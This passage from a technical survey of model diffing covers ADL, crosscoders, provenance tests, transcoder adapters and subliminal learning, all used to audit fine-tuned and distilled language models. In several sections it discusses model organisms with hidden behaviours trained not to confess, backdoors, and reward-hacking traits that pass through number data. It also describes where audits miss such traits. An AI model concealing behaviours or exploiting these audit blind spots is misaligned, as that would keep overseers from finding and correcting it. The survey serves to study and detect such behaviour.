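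Some of the signal that ADL loses is still in the model. Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on mixtures from 1:0 to 1:2, and Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and led to better agent grades at every ratio. Diff Mining can add up many small increases, so the topic doesn't have to dominate an average, as it does for ADL. The ADL team had already seen a hint of this, because ADL's token lists became more relevant towards the last layer. Both papers use the same agent, which makes the results comparable, but the comparison isn't independent because three members of the ADL team also worked on Diff Mining.

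### Chat tuning leaves little to read

Mixtures are still very different from real post-training, so ADL was also tested on three ordinary chat models (two Llama models and Qwen3 1.7B), with their pretrained versions as the reference. The tests showed no clear trace of chat tuning. The only possible trace was at one position in Qwen3, where a grader marked seven Chinese phrases as relevant, including one meaning "under the circumstances", but these could easily be noise.

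This test was also harder to pass. The team didn't have the real chat-tuning data, so it used a public chat dataset instead and gave the grader a generic description of chat tuning. Few words are specific to being a helpful assistant, whereas a grader can link "oven" to baking. The blank result therefore shows that ADL can't identify chat tuning in this form, but the average difference could still contain a consistent shift that doesn't correspond to particular words.

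Specialised but realistic fine-tunes left traces of intermediate strength. The team tested three versions of a 3B Qwen model that other researchers had trained to interpret images, one each for biomedical, food and remote-sensing images. The token lists were almost useless, though steering had a small effect. An agent that only read the ADL results clearly beat the agent with 50 prompts and no diff. It lost this advantage when it could also send five prompts, because it often described a picture in words and then asked the model to describe that picture.

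Another experiment could give the impression that ADL copes well with broad changes. It compared false-fact organisms with the pretrained base instead of the chat model they started from, so the difference included all of chat tuning as well as the false fact. Across five false facts in each of two models, the agent's grades did not differ significantly, although the traces were somewhat fainter.

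The agent only had to identify the false fact, though. The average difference is the sum of a part from chat tuning and a part from the narrow fine-tune. Finding the narrow part shows that the chat part is too weak or too scattered to hide it, but not that anyone could interpret the chat part. Comparing a base model with its ordinary chat version leaves only the chat part, and ADL found almost nothing in that comparison. The narrow training also came last in every organism. Later stages could partly overwrite a narrow stage that came early in a long post-training run, so the result is only weak evidence about that case.

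### What success on a narrow organism is worth

A method that succeeds on these organisms can detect a strong shift that appears on nearly all text. Such a method is useful for auditing a model fine-tuned on a single topic, but its success is weak evidence for claims about post-training at a large developer. Failure on these organisms is more informative, because a method that misses an obvious trace will probably miss a faint one. The same caution applies to the results for Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem and colleagues tested on ten organisms of the same four kinds.

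The ADL team recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when building a model organism, as long as the model still learns the intended behaviour. This makes the topic fainter, but there is still only one topic to find. Many changes that worry people aren't tied to one topic. A model that has become more sycophantic may agree with users about everything from tax law to poetry, so a method that produces lists of words might produce nothing distinctive.

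Training can also make a model organism unrealistic by damaging it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) gives the example of two organisms that display their target behaviour about equally often but differ greatly in general chat ability, and it recommends checking chat ability and factual knowledge as well as the target behaviour. Such damage matters for diffing too, because it adds differences unrelated to the behaviour under study.

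### Organisms built to be less obvious

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) varied how their organisms learned, partly in response to ADL's results. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half the versions on 40,000 documents about the behaviour and the other half on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They then trained all 56 not to confess.

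An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Among models with the milder training against confession, tools that read or changed activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents, but left it at about 34% on models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger training against confession, these tools made the agent slightly worse on both groups. The most successful tool had the model continue many different pieces of raw text, without using its internals, and raised the overall success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%.

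These results fit the idea that document training makes interpretability look easier than it is, but they don't isolate the cause. The two groups differ both in the format of their training data and in whether it included ordinary conversations. None of the tools compared a model with a reference, so AuditBench tests interpretability in general, not diffing. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models are still narrow fine-tunes.

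Some of the smaller AuditBench organisms may be hard to audit because there is little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a planned check of 13 of them, which only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show it more often than the control, the ordinary Qwen3 14B, by a margin whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 20 percentage points.

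In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this problem. They trained 61 organisms on two 1B models, using three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each quirk, they adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the different training methods produced it about equally often. Nearly all the versions showed the quirk at a rate within 6 percentage points of their common reference model's, and they showed it on at most 1% of unrelated prompts.

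That reference model was their most realistic organism. The training data for OLMo 2, one of the two base models, is fully public, so the team could rerun its original DPO stage with the quirk added to part of the data. For the food preference, for example, they rewrote answers already in the dataset. The team trained the quirks into the other organisms after post-training, using documents, conversations or preference pairs, sometimes mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data.

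The team then tried ADL-style steering, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). The results varied widely between organisms that behaved almost identically. The integrated organisms were often among the hardest to read. Apart from that, no ranking of the training methods held across quirks, tools and base models, so an auditing method can look good or bad depending on which organism its developers chose.

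The integrated organisms could be harder to interpret because a quirk may leave a fainter trace when its training examples are mixed into a varied dataset. The diff may also contain more changes unrelated to the quirk, because the team by default compares each organism with its ancestor, which for these models is presumably the checkpoint before the whole DPO stage. A real auditor would face both problems. However, the evidence comes from 1B models with simple quirks, and the team repeated training with different data orders only for the baking quirk.

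The most encouraging diffing result on a harder model organism comes from the Llama 3.3 70B model that has 52 false beliefs about reward models and was also trained to hide them. In a single pass over general text, Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. However, they had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them, and some matches are loose. For example, they counted the token "JavaScript" as a match for the belief that reward models penalise semicolons in JavaScript, but an auditor who saw only the token would still have to work out the rest of the belief.

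The order of the tokens also fits the constant-push account. All 52 beliefs are about AI reward models, and variants of "AI" ranked first through fourth. "Kotlin" and "chocolate", which each belong to a single belief, ranked lower.

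## What if the base checkpoint is missing or is not the true ancestor?

In nearly every experiment so far, the researchers had the right reference model, usually because they had trained the suspect model themselves. Auditors of real models often don't have the right reference.

Sometimes the developer never released the base model. For example, the SAE behind the persona features came from GPT-4o's base model, which OpenAI hasn't published, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. A developer can also publish the chat model's weights but not the pretrained checkpoint.

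In other cases the auditor has only a relative of the true base. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical family in its experiments. Llemma, a mathematics model, is a fine-tune of Code Llama, which is a fine-tune of Llama 2 7B. An auditor who compares Llemma with Llama 2 will find what Llemma learned about mathematics mixed with what Code Llama had learned about programming.

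An auditor with the right base may also find nothing, because the base already had the trait. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports a tendency to side with the Chinese Communist Party on sensitive topics in both Qwen3-8B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on it. If the trait came from their common base, a diff of either model against that base would miss it.

Finally, the claimed ancestry could be false. Zhu and colleagues don't report a false claim, but their results show that a shared architecture doesn't prove two models are related. They found no sign that Palmyra-Fin-70B is related to Llama 2 70B, although the two have the same architecture. They did find that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, is related to Llama 2 70B.

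### The arithmetic of a wrong reference

Suppose the auditor can't get the true base B and uses a proxy P instead. Subtraction then gives

h_S − h_P = (h_S − h_B) + (h_B − h_P)

The first bracket is the change the auditor wants to measure, and the second is the difference between the true base and the proxy, which is unrelated to the training under audit.

Suppose the wanted change has length 1 and the mismatch has length 5, at right angles to it. The squared length of the computed difference is 1 + 25 = 26, so the wanted change makes up 1/26 of it, or about 4%. The cosine similarity between the computed difference and the wanted change is about 0.2. In general, if the mismatch is at right angles to the wanted change and r times as long, the wanted change makes up 1/(1 + r²) of the squared length.

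A ratio of five is plausible. In the Tülu 3 pipeline, SFT moved the co-activation graph about eight times as far as RL with PPO did. Graph distances aren't vector lengths, but an auditor trying to isolate that RL stage with only the pretrained base would face a large mismatch.

Running the models on more text doesn't help, because the mismatch is as systematic as the change. The mismatch does less harm if it is scattered over many directions, which may be why ADL still found false facts when it used the pretrained base as its reference.

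Averaging several siblings can help too. If each of n siblings has moved 5 units from the common base, all at right angles to one another, their average is only 5/√n from that base. Four siblings reduce the mismatch to 2.5 and raise the wanted share to about 14%. Raising it to half would take 25 siblings. But siblings often share some changes, such as those from similar chat tuning, and averaging doesn't reduce that part of the mismatch.

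| Reference | What subtraction returns |
|---|---|
| The true base | The wanted change |
| An ancestor of the true base | The wanted change plus everything that changed in between |
| A sibling from the same base | The wanted change minus the sibling's own change |
| A later version of the suspect | Only the later change, with its sign reversed |
| A true base that already has the trait | The wanted change, with no sign of the trait |

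A later version of the model is the worst substitute for the base, because it already contains the change you are looking for, which then cancels out of the diff completely. A sibling can cancel part of the change. If the sibling's own training made 80% of the same change, the diff shows only the remaining 20%.

### Comparing models from different families

If every model in a family has a trait, comparing them with each other won't reveal it, but comparing one of them with an unrelated model that lacks the trait can. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore compared models from different developers, so they first had to decide which activations to pair across the models.

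Different tokenizers split the same text in different places. One might treat "1989" as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9". The alignment algorithm moves through both token sequences at once. If the next two tokens don't contain the same text, it adds tokens to whichever side is shorter until the text matches. It then keeps only the activation at the last token on each side, here "1989" and "9", in the hope that this activation represents the meaning of the whole piece. In a test on 1,000 texts for each of two model pairs, it completely aligned 99.2% of the texts for one pair and 99.1% for the other. Most failures were chats with unusual characters, such as emoji and curly quotation marks. After a failure, the algorithm discards the rest of the text.

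They trained their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder on 100 million aligned pairs of activations from the two models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chats. It reserves 5% of its 131,072 latents for model A and 5% for model B, and both models share the other 90%:

h_A ≈ b_A + Σ_{j reserved for A, or shared} f_j d_j,A

h_B ≈ b_B + Σ_{j reserved for B, or shared} f_j d_j,B

A latent reserved for A has no direction in B, so errors in reconstructing B can't pull it towards a concept that both models have. In an ordinary crosscoder trained on the same two models, even the 500 latents most specific to one model kept a direction in the other, on average roughly an eighth as long. The two residual streams don't need to be the same length, because each model has its own directions.

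On synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, 51 of them exclusive to each model, the new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept, which is the realistic case. It also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade, since an auditor can discard false positives but can't investigate concepts the design missed.

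### What the two comparisons found

The first comparison was between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Qwen's reserved latents included one for CCP alignment and narrower ones for the status of Taiwan, the status of Hong Kong and criticism of Chinese lending as a "debt trap". Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. The standard crosscoder found only a single, less exclusive version of the CCP latent.

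The second comparison was between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model built on Qwen. The DeepSeek side had another CCP latent. The OpenAI side had one latent that makes the model identify itself as ChatGPT and another that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

The copyright latent is the most impressive result, because the researchers hadn't known about that difference. Earlier work had led them to expect the political ones.

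Steering confirmed that these latents affect behaviour. Qwen normally refuses a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the CCP direction produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Claude Opus 4.1 rated answers across 30 prompts as steadily more aligned with the CCP as the steering grew stronger. The same latent had almost no effect on Llama. Adding the copyright direction made GPT-OSS-20B refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Subtracting it removed the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting the real work.

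The evidence that the latents are exclusive is weaker. To test exclusivity, the researchers fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They used the map to transfer a latent's direction to the other model, steered both models and had Claude rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, and all the latents described above got the maximum of 5.

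But a Llama latent for floating islands also scored 5. Steering with it made Llama describe an island resort, while the transferred direction made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". Qwen probably does have a concept of a floating island, and either the map failed to carry the direction across or Qwen represents the concept differently. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that exclusivity applies to the representation, not the concept. A score of 5 therefore shows only that the latent has no counterpart under this map.

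The results also depend on the random seed. The researchers trained the Llama and Qwen crosscoder with three seeds, and all three runs found the CCP latent. Only two found American exceptionalism, and the narrower Chinese topics were equally unreliable. Most of the reserved latents didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers had Claude read a description of each latent and flag the potentially harmful ones, then checked the interesting cases by steering. An auditor who follows this procedure could easily overlook a difference if the latent's description sounds harmless.

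### What an unrelated reference takes away

The weights of two models with different architectures can't be subtracted, because their matrices don't correspond. ADL doesn't work either, because it subtracts activations, and a given coordinate in Llama's residual vector is unrelated to the same coordinate in Qwen's, even if the vectors have the same length. Diff Mining needs a shared tokenizer. That leaves methods that learn a correspondence between the models, such as crosscoders and linear maps, and each adds its own errors to the diff.

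The comparison also can't show which stage of training caused a difference. Llama and Qwen differ in their pretraining data, their architecture and every step of their post-training, and the diff combines the effects of all these differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where any of their latents came from.

DeepSeek's model, for example, may have inherited the CCP trait from Qwen's pretraining or acquired it from DeepSeek's own training. Jiralerspong and Bricken didn't compare the Qwen and DeepSeek models with each other, and that comparison wouldn't show which explanation is right, since both models have the trait either way. An auditor would have to look for it in the pretrained Qwen checkpoint. An unrelated reference is therefore most useful for finding a trait, while the true base, if available, is most useful for finding out when it arose. The crosscoder also isn't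 an obvious replacement for ordinary diffing, because in preliminary experiments it sometimes had difficulty distinguishing a base from its own fine-tune.

### Checking the ancestry in the weights

Before trusting a reference, an auditor can test whether the suspect is related to it. Zhu and colleagues use the fact that the hidden units of an MLP have no natural order. Random initialisation is as likely to put a given unit in one position as in any other, so if two models started from separate random weights, their similar units should share positions only by chance. Fine-tuning changes the units but not their positions.

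The test pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, using each unit once, and checks whether the pairing preserves the units' order. If a layer had only five units, two unrelated models would have a 1 in 5! (1 in 120) chance of preserving the order perfectly. Real layers have thousands of units, so the test uses a rank correlation instead of requiring a perfect match, and combines the results from all the layers. This gives an exact p-value for the hypothesis that the models are independent, without any retraining.

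Zhu and colleagues tried it on the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. It detected all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. It also didn't falsely match two models that the team trained on the same data from different random weights. Similarity between models with the same architecture can mislead cruder tests. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) cites evidence that the weights of such models converge to a shared low-dimensional subspace. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change that subspace, so the subspace alone can't produce a match in this test.

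The test still linked Llemma to Llama 2 without difficulty after 750 billion tokens of further training, equal to 37.5% of the tokens used to train Llama 2 itself. Other fingerprints seem to be less durable. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that existing methods largely track how similar the training text is, so continued training on very different text can hide a true descendant. It proposes looking for traces of the random initialisation instead, and tests this on descendants of Llama 2 7B with between 5 million and 500 billion tokens of further training.

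Reordering the hidden units after training is enough to invalidate the exact test, so Zhu and colleagues also built a more robust one. In these models, each MLP has two input matrices whose hidden units must be in the same order for the network to work. The second test pairs up the two models' units separately for each matrix and checks whether the two pairings agree. Reordering changes both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't affect whether they agree. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but its output was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 unrelated model pairs, as a true p-value would be, and was practically zero for the related ones.

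The test also works on models of different sizes. Meta had said it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which layers of the larger model had survived. An auditor could use such a match to work out which parts of the two models can be compared.

A tiny p-value doesn't prove that the reference is the right one. The test can't distinguish a parent from a sibling, so Llama 2, Code Llama and any other fine-tune of either would all pass as relatives of Llemma. The auditor can use it to rule out an unrelated model, but could still choose the wrong relative. The test also counts a student trained from fresh weights on a teacher's outputs as independent of the teacher.

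Graded similarity scores might narrow down the relationship, but the evidence is thin. *TokenPrint* (2026) reports average scores of 0.332 for a base and its fine-tune (from only three pairs), 0.276 for models of the same lineage, 0.248 for successive generations and 0.166 for unrelated models. Models trained on identical data scored 0.349, higher than fine-tunes, so a high score doesn't prove descent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more cautious method that returns a set of candidates that should include every true relative with a chosen probability. An auditor could then run the diff against each candidate.

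### Checking the ancestry from outputs alone

Without the suspect model's weights, an auditor can only compare behaviour, and overall similarity is a poor guide to ancestry. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Llama 2's predictions were closer to those of the original Llama, which Meta had trained separately, than to those of Code Llama, which descends from Llama 2.

Unusual mistakes are stronger evidence of ancestry. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and picks 40 that the source model gets confidently wrong and an unrelated model answers differently. It tests the suspect model on each question several times, rotating the positions of the options, and counts how often the suspect gives the source's wrong answer. In one example, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B gave 39 of its base model's 40 answers, while an unrelated Qwen model gave 10. On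 randomly chosen questions the gap was much smaller, 32 against 21.

Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives. Four older methods detected between 7% and 19%. Much of that gap comes from prompt formatting. In many pairs in the main test, the source received plain text while the suspect received chat-formatted prompts, which hurt the older methods badly. When both received plain text, Stemma detected 89.8% and the best older method detected 81.6%.

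A 1% false positive rate can also make a large share of alarms false when an auditor tests many candidates. Suppose an auditor checks a suspect against 50 possible ancestors, one of them real. The expected number of false alarms is 49 × 0.01 = 0.49, compared with 0.88 correct detections, so more than a third of all alarms would be false. Zhang and colleagues advise against basing a decision on the score alone. A positive result shows only that two models belong to the same family, so, like the weight tests, it can't distinguish an ancestor from a sibling.

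*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact p-values without access to the suspect's weights, by using the order of the possible ancestor's training data. The possible ancestor's developer has to disclose at least part of that order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The test also needs either a large amount of the suspect's text or a set of retrained models for comparison.

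## What can a diff show when a model was distilled from another?

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. The student therefore has two sources, its own starting weights and the teacher's outputs, and an auditor can compare it with either. A comparison with the starting weights shows what distillation changed. A comparison with the teacher may show where a change came from. If the student has some trait, the two comparisons together narrow down its source:

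| Starting model has the trait | Teacher has the trait | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The teacher |
| Yes | No | The starting model |
| Yes | Yes | Either one |
| No | No | Something else in training, such as other data |

Even the first row identifies only a likely source of the trait, because the student may have picked it up from other training data. A developer could check by distilling a teacher that lacks the trait into a second student with the same starting weights.

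The comparison with the teacher is usually the harder one. DeepSeek made several small reasoning models by training Qwen and Llama models to imitate its much larger R1. Their architectures differ from R1's, so an auditor can't subtract one model from the other and would need to learn a correspondence between them, for example with a cross-architecture crosscoder. Subtraction works when teacher and student share a base. In experiments on such pairs, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a trait's direction in the teacher and its direction in the student share a trait-specific component.

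A student trained from scratch has no useful starting model to compare it with, because its initial weights are random and a diff against them would include everything the student learned. The remaining options are to compare it with the teacher or with another student trained from the same random weights. Two detailed studies of distilled reasoning models cover the easier case, in which the student started from a public base model.

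### The change as a sparse add-on

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 800,000 samples of R1's output. Like other reasoning models, it writes a long chain of steps before it answers.

A crosscoder describes what the residual stream contains. A transcoder adapter describes what the MLPs do to it. At each of the student's 28 layers, Hu and colleagues replaced the MLP with the base's original MLP and added a small network T beside it, trained so that

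MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_student(x)

where x is the MLP's input. The adapter is a sum over 8,192 latents per layer:

T(x) = b + Σ_j a_j(x) d_j, with a_j(x) = max(0, e_j · x + c_j)

Latent j fires when the input matches the direction e_j closely enough, and adds the direction d_j to the residual stream. The base model's MLP supplies everything that distillation did not change, so every latent describes part of the change. With an ordinary crosscoder, one has to find the changed latents among thousands of shared ones.

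Training pushes the patched model to match the student's next-token probabilities and its activations at every layer, while an L1 penalty keeps most latents inactive. Another loss term passes activations from one model through the remaining layers of the other and penalises any change in the output. When the team left this term out, the activations still matched closely, but mixing layers from the two models distorted the output more. The training text was 50,000 reasoning transcripts, about 380 million tokens, written by another reasoning model, QwQ-32B.

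The patched model keeps the student's own attention blocks and embeddings, which might already be enough to make it reason. To rule this out, Hu and colleagues tested a hybrid with the base's MLPs and no adapter. They measured how often each model disagreed with the student about the most likely next token:

| Model | Disagreement with the student |
|---|---|
| Base | 39.2% |
| Hybrid without an adapter | 28.5% |
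| Sparsest adapter (0.1 active latents per layer) | 13.6% |
| Densest adapter (10 active latents per layer) | 9.2% |

The hybrid wrote short answers and showed little sign of reasoning. With an adapter, its answers were about as long as the student's, and it typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy gained from distillation on four mathematics and science benchmarks.

### Why the student says "wait"

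A language model sorted 7,000 of the latents by the text that activated them and the words they promoted. About 48% related to general language and 37% to technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only about 8% related to behaviors specific to reasoning models, such as expressing doubt or checking a result. Hu and colleagues infer that distillation may have added more domain knowledge than reasoning mechanisms.

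That inference is weak. The transcripts were 71% mathematics, so many latents would fire on technical content regardless of what distillation had changed. A count also weights trivial and important latents equally, although the team's own study of hesitation shows that a few latents can matter a lot.

The student often interrupts itself with "wait". On one competition problem, the patched model gave the correct answer, 70, but its most likely next word was still "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced this prediction with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each input token and active latent contributed. The main contributors were latents that promote hesitation words. These latents depended partly on others that fire on the formatting around the prompt, and otherwise mostly on representations the base model already had. The proposed answer contributed almost nothing, and the team found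 no latents for checking the work or expressing uncertainty.

They then collected all 5,623 latents of these two kinds, about 2.4% of the adapter. Removing them cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and the average answer length from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Adding them to the hybrid, which almost never hesitated, raised the frequency to 8.2. Changing 50,000 random latents had less effect.

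The shorter answers were just as accurate on three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, a set of 30 hard competition problems, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%. Suppressing the same latents in the real student also shortened its answers and slightly reduced its accuracy. Much of the hesitation therefore seems to do little to improve the answers. R1 is the obvious source of the hesitation, but the diff can't confirm this because it only compares the student with its base.

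### What the adapter leaves out

The adapters didn't recover all the accuracy, and the missing part could matter to an auditor. Sparsity is probably not the main cause, because a similar gap remained when Hu and colleagues fine-tuned all the MLP weights on the same transcripts with no sparsity penalty. They attribute the gap to the training text, which came from QwQ, while the student had learned from R1.

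If they are right, the adapter lacks whatever the student learned from R1 that QwQ's transcripts don't bring out. The missing learning that affects accuracy may be a few solution techniques. But the transcripts cover only mathematics, code and science, so an adapter could also miss a political bias like the one the cross-architecture crosscoder found in another of DeepSeek's distilled models. Benchmark accuracy wouldn't reveal this, because an adapter could recover all of the lost accuracy and still miss the bias.

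Separately, no latent describes the changes to attention and embeddings. The patched model includes these changes, so they don't lower its scores. They account for the drop in disagreement from 39.2% to 28.5%, over a quarter of the total. Part of the accuracy gap may also be due to instability, since 8.3% of answers from the adapter used in the hesitation study broke down into repetitive text, compared with 0.2% of the student's.

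### Rebuilding the reasoning model from its base

An auditor can also test an explanation of what training changed by trying to reproduce the change in the base model, an approach known as constructive diffing. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* does this for reasoning models.

The researchers used a very small SAE to sort 430,122 sentences of reasoning into 10 to 20 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to continue as the reasoning model did, and they trained one general vector to capture the overall style of reasoning. The base model then writes the solution with its weights unchanged. At each token, the method uses the SAE to pick the kind of step that should come next from the reasoning model's activations, and adds the matching vector to the base model's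 activations.

The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that steering closes:

recovery = (steered base − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The 2025 version of the paper gives these results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Base | Reasoning model's training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Distilled from R1 | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 17.7% |
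| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled from R1 | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Distilled from R1 | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Distilled from R1 | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | RL (QwQ-32B) | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

The paper concludes that the base model already has the skills and that training mainly teaches it when to use them. The QwQ result fits this well, since the method steered only 12% of tokens, but the results for the distilled models fit much less well. With the same 32B base, steering failed to recover 11.4 points for the distilled model and 2.0 for QwQ.

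Distillation may add more new skills than RL. A student can copy a technique that its base model would never have produced, whereas RL can only reward what the model already does at least occasionally. But QwQ is the only RL-trained model in the comparison, and the steering vectors may work badly in the smaller models. On easier school problems, steering recovered 56.1% of the gap for the same Llama pair, compared with 3.5% here.

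The 91% also makes timing look more important than it was. The base model scored 76.8% with only the general style vector, a gain of 13.4 points out of the full 21. It scored 77.8% with the trained vectors applied at random moments. Choosing the right vector at the right time added 6.6 points to that.

The reasoning model also contributes more than the slogan implies. At each steered token, the method tries several strengths and keeps the result to which the reasoning model assigns the highest probability. Some of the skill could come from this selection, which none of the three ablations was designed to remove.

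For an auditor, a change in when a model uses a skill can be as serious as a new skill. A backdoor may simply attach a skill the model already had, such as writing insecure code, to a new trigger.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also inherit something that its training data never mention. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

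1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of random numbers.
2. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. The student, usually a copy of the same model without the prompt, trains on the remaining numbers.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before. ADL's cat-loving model organism had acquired its preference from number sequences too.

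The original explanation relies on a shared starting point. Let θ be the weights that both models start from, and suppose training on the trait moves the teacher by a small amount εa, where a is the direction of the change. On an input x, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about εG(x)a, where the matrix G(x) gives the effect of each weight on each output. If the student takes one gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, with learning rate η, its weights change by

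Δθ = ηε · average over x of [ G(x)ᵀ G(x) a ]

The component of this change along the teacher's own change is

a · Δθ = ηε · average over x of ‖G(x)a‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. If the models start from different weights, their G matrices differ, and the squared length becomes the dot product of two different vectors, which can have either sign.

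Suppose a teacher and a student each have two weights, p and q, that start at 0. In both networks, the preference for cats is p and the score for some number is p + q. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises its p to 1, which also raises its score for the number to 1. The student is then trained to match only that score. Gradient descent raises the student's two weights equally until they add up to 1, so its p ends at 0.5 and it acquires half the teacher's preference. If the preference depended instead on a third weight that didn't affect the number's score, the student would acquire none of it.

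The argument covers one small step towards the teacher's exact outputs. It doesn't establish how large the effect is, and it doesn't strictly apply to a teacher that got its trait from a prompt or to a student that takes many steps on sampled numbers.

### Does the student need the same start?

Early results suggested that a teacher's preferences don't transfer to a student from a different model family. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* tested preferences for three animals, with OLMo teaching Qwen and Qwen teaching OLMo, and concluded that nothing transferred. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests this is because the teacher turns its preference into a pattern of numbers almost as a random network would, so only a student with nearly the same internal structure can recover the preference from the pattern.

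Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found exceptions. They used small Pythia and OLMo models and counted how often a student was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
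| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first four rows are for Pythia. Transfer between unrelated models is real in these tests, since it appears in far more runs than chance would produce, but it is usually tiny. In Pythia, the largest effects between different models tended to come after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

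A shared start matters less if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of sampled text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a passage and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for every next token. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The teacher's probabilities for animal words explain much of this transfer, because removing those words from the loss reduced it sharply, and almost eliminated it in one direction between two Pythia models of different sizes.

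Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on the rank of the LoRA adapters and disappears when training updates all the weights. It also depends on context. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. Tang, Anand and Paulo did get transfer while updating all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA isn't necessary. Because the effect depends on context, an auditor who questions a student under the wrong system prompt could find nothing.

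*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that harmful traits, such as backdoors and a tendency to cheat, can pass this way as well as harmless ones like a favourite animal. After training only on numbers from a teacher that won games by hacking, students tried to hack in 58.3% of episodes. In every experiment, students showed the traits less strongly than their teachers did.

### What a check of the training data misses

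An auditor who reads the training data of such a student sees only numbers, and a filter for suspicious words finds nothing to remove. On-policy distillation is harder to audit, because the student writes the text itself and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to it, which a saved copy of the text doesn't include. Finding nothing suspicious in the data is therefore weak evidence that the student hasn't picked up unwanted traits from the teacher, especially if the two share a base model.

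Reading isn't the only way to examine data, though. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, cite a method by Nathan Hu, Sanmi Koyejo and Christopher Potts that recovers a teacher's trait from the distillation data by optimising a prompt. Their own method, the weight lens, needs no data at all. For each candidate word w, they compute a unit direction τ_w from the base's activations on short phrases such as "This is a cat", minus the average for the other candidates. They then score the word by

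s(w) = Σ_m ‖τ_wᵀ ΔW_m‖²

where the sum runs over every matrix that writes to the residual stream. In the earlier beekeeping toy, where ΔW = 2uvᵀ and v has length 1, "bee" scores 4 and words about weather or money score 0.

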